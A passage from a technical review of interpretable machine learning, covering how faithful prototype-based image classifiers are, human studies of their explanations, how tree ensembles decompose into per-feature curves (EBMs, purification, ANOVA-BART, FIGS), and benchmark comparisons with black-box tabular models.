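| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 82.5 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6 | – | 91.9 | 5.9 |

The first three networks typically still assign a wing more than four fifths of its original evidence when the wing is gone. The drop in accuracy without retraining is harder to interpret, since the networks had not been trained on isolated regions, but retraining recovered only part of the loss. ProtoViT did so badly partly because its regions are small. It reached 44.8% with the larger parts that IsoPartFormer uses.

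IsoPartFormer divides the object into six parts and passes each through the backbone separately. Its total score is the exact sum of a score for each part and each of the 15 pairs of parts, and each of these scores depends only on the pixels of the parts it refers to. The rank correlation between a part's reported contribution and the effect of removing that part was 0.94, compared with 0.17 for ProtoPNet and 0.11 for ProtoViT. IsoPartFormer's accuracy was 0.7 points lower than that of a version that didn't isolate the parts. Its backbone is much larger than those of the other three networks, so comparing it with them in the table doesn't show that isolating parts makes a network more accurate.

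The guarantee is also incomplete, because an earlier step uses the whole photograph to divide it into parts. When Tomczyk and colleagues repeated that step after each removal, the rank correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Replacing the background with one from another photograph changed 21.5% of the predictions.

Automatic scores for prototype quality can miss these problems. Researchers often measure whether a prototype marks the same body part in different photographs (consistency) and whether it stays there after small changes to the image (stability). In Tomczyk and colleagues' tests, ProtoPNet scored 2.5 out of 100 for consistency, while the network by Zhu and colleagues scored 63.0. Yet Zhu and colleagues' network kept 85.6% of a part's evidence after the part was painted over, slightly more than ProtoPNet, so a prototype can mark the same part reliably even when most of its score comes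 from elsewhere in the image.

### Judging the matches

Only experiments with people can show whether the matches look right. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reported the first such studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, each with 50 participants recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants rated the similarity between prototypes and the regions matched to them. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlation was negative in both tasks that included ratings (−0.25 and −0.52), but neither result was statistically significant.

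Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise this method. They think people use rating scales too differently for the results to be reliable, and that the usual rectangles can include areas the heat map doesn't highlight. In their own study, they trained six designs on birds, cars and seven groups of cats and dogs, and outlined the most active area of the heat map instead of using rectangles. Participants had the simpler task of choosing either, both or neither of two examples shown side by side.

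The table shows how often participants accepted a prototype as a relevant part of the object, how often they accepted a match as similar, and how often they could predict the network's output in a separate task.

| Design | Prototype accepted (%) | Match accepted (%) | Output predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
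| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

Prototypes that make sense on their own don't guarantee sensible matches. Participants accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches, and no design did better. The side-by-side format may have affected the exact figures, since a mediocre match can look worse next to a good one. But Davoodi and colleagues used the prototypes that mattered most to each classification, not matches that the networks had scored as weak.

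They also explain the gap convincingly. A classifier only needs each image to be closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones. If a photograph of a fox is at distance 5 from the fox prototype and at least 6 from all the others, the network classifies it correctly, even if 5 is too far for any visible resemblance. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the cats and dogs with just one prototype per group, although its prototypes looked very different from the regions they matched.

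One response is to let people remove bad prototypes. In ProtoPDebug, a method by Bontempelli and colleagues, a person marks which prototypes the network should forget or keep, and further training adjusts the network to follow those choices. This suits prototypes that show background or another obvious distraction, but it is less suited to bad matches, because a sensible prototype of a beak may match a beak in one photograph and a twig in the next. Davoodi and colleagues note that work on debugging with human help had not included a full evaluation of interpretability.

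*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split prototypes. In its user study, when participants judged a prototype's patches inconsistent, they sorted the patches into two concepts, and the method made a new prototype for each. Participants then judged whether each new prototype was more consistent than the original. The study tests whether people see a single concept in each prototype, which is only part of what they need to understand a match.

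*Tell me why* (2025) measured the same property without changing the network. For each prototype, it took 50 random images in which that prototype contributed to the prediction, then used people's judgements to find what share fell into the most common category. One prototype matched a bird's breast in all 50 images, and another matched a human in 82%. A third responded to text in the photographs, such as signatures, which may be a bias in the dataset.

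### Predicting the output

A person might disagree with the matches and still predict the network's choice. Davoodi and colleagues tested this by showing participants the ten best-matching prototypes for an image, each with its relative score and a number that stood for its class. Participants then guessed which class the network had chosen. They were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet, even though people accepted only 40.4% of its matches as similar.

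The class numbers probably explain much of this success, because a participant could ignore the pictures and look for the number that appeared most often or had the highest scores. The result therefore shows only that people can follow the last step of the calculation. Davoodi and colleagues also left out every image that the network would have classified differently using the ten prototypes alone. For ProtoPool on birds, these ten reproduced only 12% of the network's decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39%. ProtoPool's shared prototypes also made the task harder, because each came with three class numbers instead of one.

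People did much worse when they had to rely on the pictures. Kim and colleagues showed participants ProtoPNet's evidence for four possible species, without similarity scores, weights or class names, and asked which species was correct. ProtoPNet had classified all the photographs correctly, so the right answer was also the network's prediction. Participants chose it 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

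With ProtoTree, participants scored only 33.8%, even though Kim and colleagues had reduced the task to the last two decisions in the tree. Participants had trouble judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph. The tree structure was apparently not the obstacle, since they scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree. ProtoTree's short paths make its logic easy to follow, but each step depends on a similarity that people may not see.

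Participants did better with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that highlights important regions of the image with a heat map, and chose the correct species 71.2% of the time. This result counts against the assumption that an explanation built into the model must be more useful than one added afterwards. It doesn't prove that heat maps are generally better than prototypes, because Grad-CAM explained a different network and each method had its own interface.

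Tomczyk and colleagues used a similar task in a pilot study with 33 people, who saw evidence for four species and chose the one they thought was correct. Their choices matched the network's prediction 51.5% of the time for IsoPartFormer, 46.5% for ProtoViT and 38.4% for Grad-CAM. This is weak evidence that faithful explanations make a network more predictable, because each method received only 99 answers and the paper reports no significance test for this measure.

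### Noticing mistakes

People who use a network's advice may benefit most from recognising when it is wrong. In another of Kim and colleagues' tasks, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, they accepted 66.0% and 62.8%, so the explanations hardly helped them distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. The results for Grad-CAM were similar, at 72.4% and 67.2%.

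Prototypes may encourage this mistake because the network always displays its best match. If the network misclassifies a bird as a similar species, the photograph will usually contain something that looks a little like that species' prototype. A participant who sees only the evidence for that species can't compare it with the evidence for others.

In Tomczyk and colleagues' pilot study, IsoPartFormer's more faithful explanations, which account exactly for the evidence behind a prediction, gave participants no visible advantage in recognising wrong predictions. Participants recognised 40.8% of IsoPartFormer's wrong predictions, compared with 44.0% of ProtoViT's and 57.1% of those explained by Grad-CAM, though the sample was too small for a firm ranking. The participants were not bird experts, and knowing that the breast contributed 30% of the evidence is little help to someone who doesn't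 know what the breast should look like.

*EPIC* (2025), which adds post-hoc prototype explanations to a trained classifier, also found that participants were confident in correct predictions on both birds and ImageNet but had difficulty identifying wrong ones. They did better than chance when they could compare the explanations for the two most likely classes, which suggests that showing evidence for an alternative class helps.

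*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a study outside image classification, in which two groups of 25 people assessed a program that plays a car-racing game. The program's prototypes are typical game situations, each linked to an action such as steering. They helped participants anticipate the program's failures but did not raise participants' overall confidence. Prototypes may be more useful for catching mistakes when the user already understands the task, since most people know how a car should take a bend but few can tell 200 species of bird apart.

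People also seem to value explanations more than their performance justifies. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars. The choices were hypothetical, but these margins are larger than the accuracy that most recent prototype networks lose on birds. Participants also rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after they learned how many answers they got right.

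## How can an ensemble of trees be split into one curve per feature?

The columns of a table already have names, so the main obstacle to reading an accurate model of tabular data is the number of rules. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from the 2022 General Social Survey, which has 4,000 respondents and 15,000 columns. A decision tree with four leaves reached an R² of 0.28 on unseen data, meaning it explained 28% of the variance in income. This tree takes four sentences to state, one per leaf. An ensemble of 500 boosted trees reached 0.55, but each tree has six levels of splits and up to 64 leaves, so the ensemble takes up to 32,000 sentences to state.

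Liu and colleagues shorten the list by extracting a few rules from the ensemble, dropping the last conditions from some of them, and giving each rule a new weight. Ten rules reached an R² of 0.50, close to the full ensemble's, but they form a new model that leaves out everything else the 500 trees learned.

A separable tree ensemble keeps all its trees but limits which features each tree can combine, so that the trees add up to a manageable number of curves and small tables.

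### Adding up trees with one split

Suppose a boosted model estimates a patient's risk of a complication, and each of its trees has only one split. The model works in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the complication. Log-odds can take any value, so the model can add up contributions without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. The starting score, or intercept, is −2.0. One tree adds 1.0 if the patient is over 50, another adds 0.5 if the patient is over 70, and a third adds 0.8 if blood pressure is above 140.

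The two age trees combine into one step function, which is 0 up to age 50, 1.0 from 50 to 70, and 1.5 above 70. A patient aged 75 with a blood pressure of 150 therefore scores

−2.0 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3

which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.3</sup>), or about 0.57. Another thousand trees of this kind would add more steps to the two curves, but there would still be only two curves to read.

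In general, the model has the form

g(E[y]) = β<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + f<sub>p</sub>(x<sub>p</sub>)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β<sub>0</sub> is the intercept, and f<sub>j</sub> is the shape function of feature j. The link function g converts a probability into log-odds, or leaves the outcome unchanged if the model predicts a quantity such as income. This equation defines a generalized additive model. Its curves reproduce every prediction exactly, unlike the SHAP curves that Selbæk and Hammer tested.

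A sum of single-feature curves can't represent an interaction. Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, defines an interaction between two features as a case where the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. For a smooth function F, this means that

E[(∂²F / ∂x<sub>j</sub>∂x<sub>k</sub>)²] > 0

so the mixed second derivative is not zero everywhere in the data. Friedman finds a clear example in bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On working days, rentals drop sharply after 8 a.m. and stay low until 5 p.m., but on other days there is no such drop. A curve for the hour plus a fixed amount for working days would have the same shape on both kinds of day. To capture the difference, the model needs a term f<sub>jk</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>, x<sub>k</sub>) for the pair, which people can view as a table or heat map.

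Whether two features interact also depends on the scale. In the patient example, high blood pressure adds 0.8 to the log-odds at any age, so the two features don't interact on that scale. They do interact in the probabilities, because high blood pressure raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.23 for a patient under 50, and from 0.38 to 0.57 for a patient of 75. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that the product of two positive numbers contains an interaction, but its logarithm doesn't, because it is the sum of their logarithms.

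### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model with curves for single features and tables for selected pairs. *InterpretML* (2019), the paper that introduced the software, describes it as a fast implementation of an algorithm that Lou, Caruana and colleagues published in 2013. Training has five main steps:

1. **Binning.** The software divides each numerical feature into intervals. All the values in one interval will receive the same contribution.
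2. **Boosting by turns.** It fits a very small tree to the current errors using only the first feature, then one using only the second, and so on. After the last feature it returns to the first.
3. **Bagging.** It trains several copies of the model on different samples of the data and averages their curves.
4. **Selecting pairs.** It holds the curves fixed and looks for pairs of features that could explain the remaining errors.
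5. **Fitting pairs.** It boosts the chosen pairs by turns, with small trees that can use only the two features of one pair.

In *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025), training begins with the constant that minimises the loss. Suppose the first tree for age then splits at 50. Above that age, outcomes are on average 0.5 higher than the current prediction, and below it they are on average 0.25 lower. With a learning rate of 0.04, the algorithm adds 0.02 to every age bin above 50 and subtracts 0.01 from every bin below. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes this as collapsing the tree into the shape function. The tree is then no longer needed, and after thousands of rounds only one list of numbers per feature remains.

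The small steps matter most when features are correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, an algorithm that took large steps could assign the whole effect to whichever feature came first. With small steps, the algorithm assigns only a little of the effect to the first feature before moving to the second, so the order of the features hardly matters.

The current software no longer works through the features strictly in turn. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, a reference page for the software, versions since February 2024 also take greedy steps by default, ten for every cyclic step. They also begin with 500 heavily regularised rounds that set the basic shape of each curve. These changes can improve accuracy, but the page warns that they may alter the curves. Different versions might therefore produce different curves from the same data, so a report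 that prints them should name the version and settings.

The same page lists the other default settings: up to 1,024 bins for single features, two leaves per tree, 16 copies of the model, and 15% of the data set aside to decide when to stop training. Averaging the copies doesn't make the model harder to read, because the average of 16 step functions is another step function. Each feature still has one curve, though it may have more steps.

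Pairs are more difficult because there are so many. A dataset with 30 features has 435 possible pairs, and the default setting keeps 0.9 times as many pairs as there are features, which would be 27. Caruana (2020), one of the method's designers, explains in lecture slides that the FAST procedure ranks pairs by how well they match the errors left over from the single-feature curves.

*Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how FAST ranks pairs of features. For each pair, FAST divides the plane of possible values into four quadrants, for example by cutting age at one value and blood pressure at another. It fits one constant in each quadrant and measures how much this reduces the error. This is much faster than fitting a full model to every pair, but four constants are a crude summary. A pattern that rises and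 falls several times can average out to almost nothing in every quadrant, and FAST would then rank the pair low.

Such failures happen in simulations, where *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework (2023)* traces some errors of EBMs, and of a neural network that also uses FAST, to true interactions that FAST missed. Hu and colleagues' alternative, GAMI-Tree, tests each pair of features with two small trees. Each tree splits on one feature and fits a bent line to the other. GAMI-Tree also alternates between fitting curves and fitting pairs, for up to five rounds by default, so it can find pairs in later rounds that it missed at first.

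In a finished EBM, each shape function acts as a lookup table that returns one contribution, according to InterpretML's developer guide, *Explainable Boosting Machine*. The model adds the contributions and converts the total with the link function. Sorting the contributions shows which features mattered most for one person. Pairs are harder to take in than curves because the default of 64 bins per feature can produce a table of 4,096 cells. *BAM* (2026) therefore restricts each pair's function to an ellipse, whose geometry a reader can get directly from the learned parameters. This makes the function easier to picture but loses some flexibility.

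### Rewriting ordinary boosted trees

An analyst can also train ordinary boosted trees, provided they are shallow, and sort their contents afterwards. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, do this with XGBoost. They treat every leaf as a separate rule and write the ensemble as a sum over all its leaves:

f(x) = Σ<sub>m</sub> v<sub>m</sub> Π<sub>j∈S<sub>m</sub></sub> I(l<sub>mj</sub> ≤ x<sub>j</sub> < u<sub>mj</sub>)

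v<sub>m</sub> is the value of leaf m multiplied by the learning rate, and S<sub>m</sub> is the set of features on the path to that leaf. I(…) is 1 if the feature's value lies between the leaf's lower and upper limits and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore 1 only for cases that reach the leaf.

The next step is to group the leaves by the features they use. Take a tree that first splits on age and then, for older patients only, on blood pressure:

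| Leaf | Value | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Age up to 50 | −0.2 | Age curve |
| Age over 50, pressure up to 140 | 0.1 | Age and pressure table |
| Age over 50, pressure over 140 | 0.5 | Age and pressure table |

If the path to a leaf splits on age twice, at 50 and at 70, the leaf involves only one feature, so it belongs to the age curve. Adding up the leaves that involve the same features produces one curve per feature and one table per pair of features. Reordering a sum doesn't change its total, so the rewritten model makes exactly the same predictions as the original ensemble.

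Tree depth limits how many features can interact. A path through a tree of depth d contains at most d splits, so no leaf can involve more than d different features. With ten features, there are at most 10 single-feature curves at depth 1, 55 curves and pair tables at depth 2, and 175 terms at depth 3. Without a limit on depth, there could be 1,023 terms.

Each shallow tree holds less information, so Yang and colleagues recommend using more trees. A hundred trees of depth 2 have at most 400 leaves, compared with 3,200 for a hundred trees of depth 5. Yang and colleagues limit the depth to 3, partly because terms with four features become too large to process. If each of four features has 100 split points, a full table of their joint effect has about 104 million cells.

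A depth-2 ensemble has the same form as an EBM but learns it in a different order. An EBM fits the single-feature curves first, then fits the pairs to the remaining errors. XGBoost chooses whichever split reduces the error most, so much of the effect of age alone can end up in the tables that pair age with another feature. The raw curves and tables can then be misleading, even though they still add up to the model's prediction.

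### Why a pair's effect is not unique

Consider a model with two yes-or-no features, A and B, and the following predictions:

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| **A absent** | 0 | 2 |
| **A present** | 2 | 6 |

One description is that each feature adds 2, and having both adds an extra 2. Another is that each feature adds 4, but the model subtracts 2 if at least one of them is present. Both give the numbers in the table. A reader would conclude from the first that the features reinforce each other, but might think from the second that they partly duplicate each other. Lengerich and colleagues present four such models and show that their outputs are identical, although their interactions look quite different.

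The functional ANOVA removes this ambiguity. It writes a function as

F(x) = f<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>) + Σ<sub>j<k</sub> f<sub>jk</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>, x<sub>k</sub>) + …

and requires every curve to average zero and every row and column of a pair table to average zero. A table that meets this condition contains only what single features can't explain. Lengerich and colleagues call this a pure interaction effect, and their procedure for reaching it is called purification.

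To purify the table above with equal weights, begin with all of the values in the pair table. The row means are 1 and 4. Subtracting them leaves (−1, 1) in the first row and (−2, 2) in the second, and the means 1 and 4 move to the effect of A. The column means are now −1.5 and 1.5. Subtracting these leaves

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| **A absent** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **A present** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

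and makes the effect of B −1.5 when it is absent and 1.5 when it is present. The effect of A still averages 2.5, so that amount moves to the intercept and leaves −1.5 and 1.5. With both features present, the prediction is 2.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5, which is 6, as before.

Purification also gives a simple way to calculate each feature's contribution. Yang and colleagues take the feature's own effect, then add half of each pair effect and a third of each three-feature effect that involves it. With A and B both present, each gets 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and adding the intercept gives the full 6. These contributions are exactly the Shapley values that the decomposition defines, so for a shallow ensemble they can be computed without sampling or approximation.

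The decomposition is unique only for a given choice of weights. Suppose that A is absent in three quarters of cases, whatever the value of B, and that B adds 2 to the prediction when A is absent and 4 when A is present. The average difference is 3 with equal weights, but weighting by these frequencies gives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. The effect of B becomes −1.25 and 1.25, the effect of A becomes −0.75 and 2.25, and the intercept falls to 1.75. The pair table changes to (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75). Every prediction stays the same, but a reader would see a smaller effect for B.

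Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right weights are the true frequencies of each combination of values. Nobody knows these frequencies exactly, so they compare equal weights, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. One pass over the rows and columns is enough with equal weights, but with other weights, subtracting the column means can make the row means nonzero again, so the algorithm repeats both steps. They prove that the amount left to move at least halves with each step, so ten steps reduce it to less than a thousandth of its initial size. In their simulations, nearly all of it moved in the first pass.

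The effect on real models can be large. Lengerich and colleagues trained depth-2 XGBoost models on the Broward County data, both to predict arrests and to imitate COMPAS scores. Many of the raw single-feature effects had the opposite sign to those in EBMs or in the same XGBoost models after purification. In a model of Californian house prices, the raw table for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, an error that purification removed.

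EBMs need less correction because they fit single features first, but they can still need some. In an EBM that predicted deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the age curve, but it did change the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function that appeared in many of the model's feature pairs. The shape of this curve near a value of 50 depended on the weights the analyst chose, so a doctor could mistake an effect of that choice for a medical pattern.

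When features are correlated, zero averages alone no longer keep the terms separate. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, uses a more general condition, hierarchical orthogonality, under which a pair's effect must be uncorrelated with any function of just one of its features. The algorithm gives each region of a tree an adjustable number. According to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), TreeHFD finds the best values by solving a quadratic problem for each tree. It can decompose a black-box ensemble that wasn't designed to be separable. But if the trees are deep, keeping only curves and pairs leaves out some of the prediction, and the curves become an approximation again.

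Even a purified pair table can mislead if the interaction between the two features depends on a third. In Friedman's simulated data, two features interact strongly when a third is 2, and equally strongly in the opposite direction when it is −2. These patterns nearly cancel when averaged over the third feature, so the pair table is almost blank. Someone who saw only this table would conclude that the two features act independently. A model limited to pairs can't represent such an effect, and a model of depth 3 represents it in a term that is much harder to draw.

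### Constraints and pruning

A depth-2 ensemble is exact but may still be too large to read. Yang and colleagues first reduce this problem by adding constraints during training. One constraint makes a curve monotone, so that, for instance, a higher income can never lower a credit score. XGBoost enforces this by rejecting any split that would put the two sides in the wrong order. Another constraint limits the number of bins, which removes small jumps from the curves. An analyst can also list the pairs of features that the trees may combine. The trees can then be deeper than two levels without containing interactions among three features.

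The designers of EBMs are more cautious about monotone training. Their software now offers it, but the reference page recommends training without the constraint and adjusting the curve to be monotone afterwards. During training, the algorithm may make up for the constraint on one feature by using another that is correlated with it, which hides the violation instead of removing it. Yang and colleagues worry instead that an adjustment after training may introduce bias and reduce accuracy. The EBM adjustment also doesn't change the pair tables, so a feature that must be monotone everywhere can't appear in any pair.

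After training, Yang and colleagues prune the model. They treat each curve or table as a single term in a linear model and apply a penalty that sets the weights of unimportant terms to zero. A second procedure then adds or removes individual terms according to how much they improve the predictions. Finally, they refit the weights of the remaining terms, which changes the height of each curve but not its shape.

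They tested this on simulated data for which they knew the correct answer:

y = 10 sin(πx<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>) + 20(x<sub>3</sub> − 0.5)² + 10x<sub>4</sub> + 5x<sub>5</sub> + noise

The data also included five irrelevant features. The unpruned model had 10 curves and 45 pair tables. Pruning left one curve for each of the five relevant features and one table for x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, which matches the true structure. The typical error on new data fell from an average of 0.51 for unpruned models to about 0.43, so the discarded terms had mostly been fitting noise.

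The results were less tidy on real data. Yang and colleagues used 18 columns of payment history to predict defaults among 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Constraints lowered the AUC from about 0.774 to 0.772. Pruning then reduced the model from 18 curves and 97 pair tables to 15 curves and 24 tables without lowering the AUC further. That is a large reduction, but 39 graphs are still a lot to study. A depth-3 model of bicycle rentals still had 8 curves, 37 pairs and 46 three-feature terms after pruning.

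Pruning, like Liu and colleagues' rule extraction, produces a different model from the original ensemble. The pruned model is still separable, so its curves describe its own predictions exactly, but they no longer describe the original ensemble's predictions. An organisation that prints the pruned curves should therefore use the pruned model to make its decisions.

### A few trees that mix features

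Another way to make a sum of trees readable is to keep it very small and let each tree use whatever features it needs. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method of this kind, FIGS. Its example is an outcome that increases by 1 if x<sub>1</sub> is positive, and by another 1 if x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> are both positive. A sum of two trees can represent this outcome with one split in the first tree and two splits in the second. A single tree needs at least five splits, because it has to repeat the second tree under both leaves of the first.

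FIGS grows all its trees at the same time:

1. It calculates the residuals, which are the differences between the outcomes and the current sum of the trees.
2. It finds the best split for every leaf of every existing tree, and the best first split for a new tree.
3. It makes the one split that reduces the error most.
4. It repeats this until it reaches a limit on the total number of splits.

Ordinary boosting finishes one tree before it starts the next, but FIGS can return to an earlier tree at any point. Tan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, each tree comes to represent a separate part of an additive function. With fewer than 15 splits, FIGS predicted better than a random forest of 100 trees on datasets about credit and repeat offending. On a small diabetes dataset, it did well with fewer than ten splits but began to overfit with more.

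Tan and colleagues also used FIGS and a variant for different patient groups to build decision aids for emergency doctors who treat children. At the same sensitivity (the share of real cases caught), specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) was up to 20% higher than for a single decision tree. Higher specificity can spare children unnecessary tests.

A FIGS tree may combine three or more features, and the same feature may appear in several trees, so no single curve shows how age affects the prediction. A reader has to follow the patient through every tree and add up the results. This is easy with a dozen splits, so a FIGS model of that size is closer to simulatability in Lipton's sense than an EBM with dozens of curves. It would lose this advantage if it had hundreds of splits.

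*Random Planted Forest* (2020) also keeps extending existing trees, but its additive version grows families of trees with exactly one tree per feature, then averages many such families. Each family contributes one step function per feature, so the average also has one curve per feature, like an EBM.

### Uncertainty about each curve

A curve can look precise even where few data points support it. EBMs show this uncertainty with error bars based on how much the 16 copies of the model differ. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) changes the algorithm to suit statistical inference. In one version, each step picks a feature at random, fits a tree to a random part of the data, and moves the tree's average into the intercept. This version builds the curves from averages of these trees instead of sums.

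Park, Kong and Kim (2025), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, take a Bayesian approach, which produces many plausible models instead of one. Their method, ANOVA-BART, builds on BART, an established way of sampling ensembles of trees in proportion to how well they fit the data and a set of prior assumptions. BART's trees can mix features freely, so its ensembles are black boxes. ANOVA-BART allows only trees of the form

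T(x) = β Π<sub>j∈S</sub> (I(x<sub>j</sub> ≤ s<sub>j</sub>) + a<sub>j</sub> I(x<sub>j</sub> > s<sub>j</sub>))

where S is the set of features in the tree, s<sub>j</sub> is the split point for feature j, and β sets the size of the effect. The number a<sub>j</sub> is minus the share of the data at or below the split, divided by the share above it.

This choice makes every tree average zero over each of its features. If 80% of patients are 70 or younger, a<sub>j</sub> for a split at 70 is −0.8 / 0.2 = −4. A tree with β = −0.1 then subtracts 0.1 for these patients and adds 0.4 for the older ones, which averages to zero. For two features split at their medians, both values of a<sub>j</sub> are −1, and β = 0.5 gives the same table of plus and minus 0.5 that purification produced above. Because the trees are already pure, ANOVA-BART doesn't need purification.

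The prior favours fewer trees and fewer features per tree, but it allows interactions among three or more features. The sampling algorithm repeatedly proposes small changes, such as adding a tree, deleting one, or replacing a feature, and accepts each with a probability that depends on the fit and the prior. Every sampled ensemble has its own age curve, and the spread of these curves shows how uncertain the effect is at each age. In Park and colleagues' experiments, ANOVA-BART was about as accurate as BART and measured uncertainty about as well.

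That spread does not account for the choice of weights. ANOVA-BART averages over each feature's own distribution, as if the features were independent. If blood pressure rises with age, the age curve gives too much weight to combinations that rarely occur, such as very old patients with low blood pressure. Drawing more samples won't correct this.

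## Do separable tree ensembles match the best models on tables of data?

A separable tree ensemble adds up curves for single features and small tables for pairs, so it loses accuracy when the outcome depends on larger combinations of features. The loss varies between datasets, and the loss a study reports also depends on which black boxes it includes and how carefully it tunes each model.

### The case for no trade-off

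Kruschel and colleagues compared models, focusing on additive ones. Among the modern additive models, EBMs and IGANN, which learns its curves with neural networks, best balanced accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues cite the comparison as strong evidence against a trade-off between the two, though they say its choice of datasets was narrow.

Billa and colleagues' own study is much broader. It uses 216 of the 450 datasets in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. The task is to predict a quantity (regression) in 137 of these and to answer a yes-or-no question (binary classification) in the other 79. They count sixteen interpretable methods, but only twelve are different, because four were run on both kinds of task and counted twice. They tried up to 50 settings for each method on each split of the data, with a limit of 6,000 seconds.

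EBMs ranked first in regression, but their lead over symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was not statistically significant. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. In a harder regression test, Billa and colleagues removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and tested the models on that quarter. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN remained the top three.

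The study also shows how much tuning can matter. The paper that introduced IGANN reported that it could outperform EBMs, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues attribute this result to a setting in that paper, which prevented EBMs from using any pairs of features.

However, they compared interpretable models only with one another. Their results support using the EBM to represent interpretable models, but don't show how much accuracy a user loses by choosing one over a black box.

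### One ranking for all models

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested EBMs and black-box models under the same rules. They kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined from 13 earlier benchmarks, rejecting duplicates, artificial data, tables extracted from images or text, and datasets with no real prediction task behind them. Each dataset has between 500 and 250,000 training rows, and its rows are independent enough for a random split into training and test data.

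They ran most models with their default settings and with 200 random configurations. For each configuration, they trained eight copies on different parts of the training data and averaged them. They repeated the whole test on 30 splits of each small dataset and nine splits of each larger one. The method's developers provided the range of settings for EBMs, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results. EBMs also had a slight advantage because a few of their training runs exceeded the one-hour limit for each configuration.

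The ranking uses Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Each pair of models competes on every dataset, and the model with the lower error wins. The ratings of two models, R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>, then give an expected win rate:

expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>) / 400</sup>)

Two models with equal ratings each have an expected win rate of 50%. A model that leads another by 400 points has an expected win rate of 10/11, or about 91%. Erickson and colleagues fix the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000.

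Researchers add new models to the ranking as they appear. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prints the October 2026 version, which has 99 entries. The table shows some of them. LightGBM and CatBoost, like XGBoost, are programs for gradient-boosted trees. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a type of pretrained network. "Tuned" means a weighted average of several configurations of the same model.

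| Model | All 51 datasets | Classification (38) | Regression (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, default | 1,192 | 1,244 | 1,043 |
| XGBoost, default | 1,209 | 1,225 | 1,212 |
| EBM, tuned | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,520 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,410 | 1,416 | 1,514 |
| Kumo-Tabular, default | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |

On a typical dataset, tuned LightGBM has about a 71% chance of beating a tuned EBM, compared with 70% for CatBoost and 98% for Kumo-Tabular. The gap between EBMs and LightGBM is too large to be due to luck in the choice of datasets, since the margins of error around their ratings don't overlap.

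EBMs do much better in classification than in regression. LightGBM's expected win rate against them is 66% in classification and 89% in regression. The regression figure is less certain because it comes from only 13 datasets, and the margin of error extends 190 points below the EBM's rating. But a default EBM is rated only 43 points above a default random forest in regression, so the weakness is probably real.

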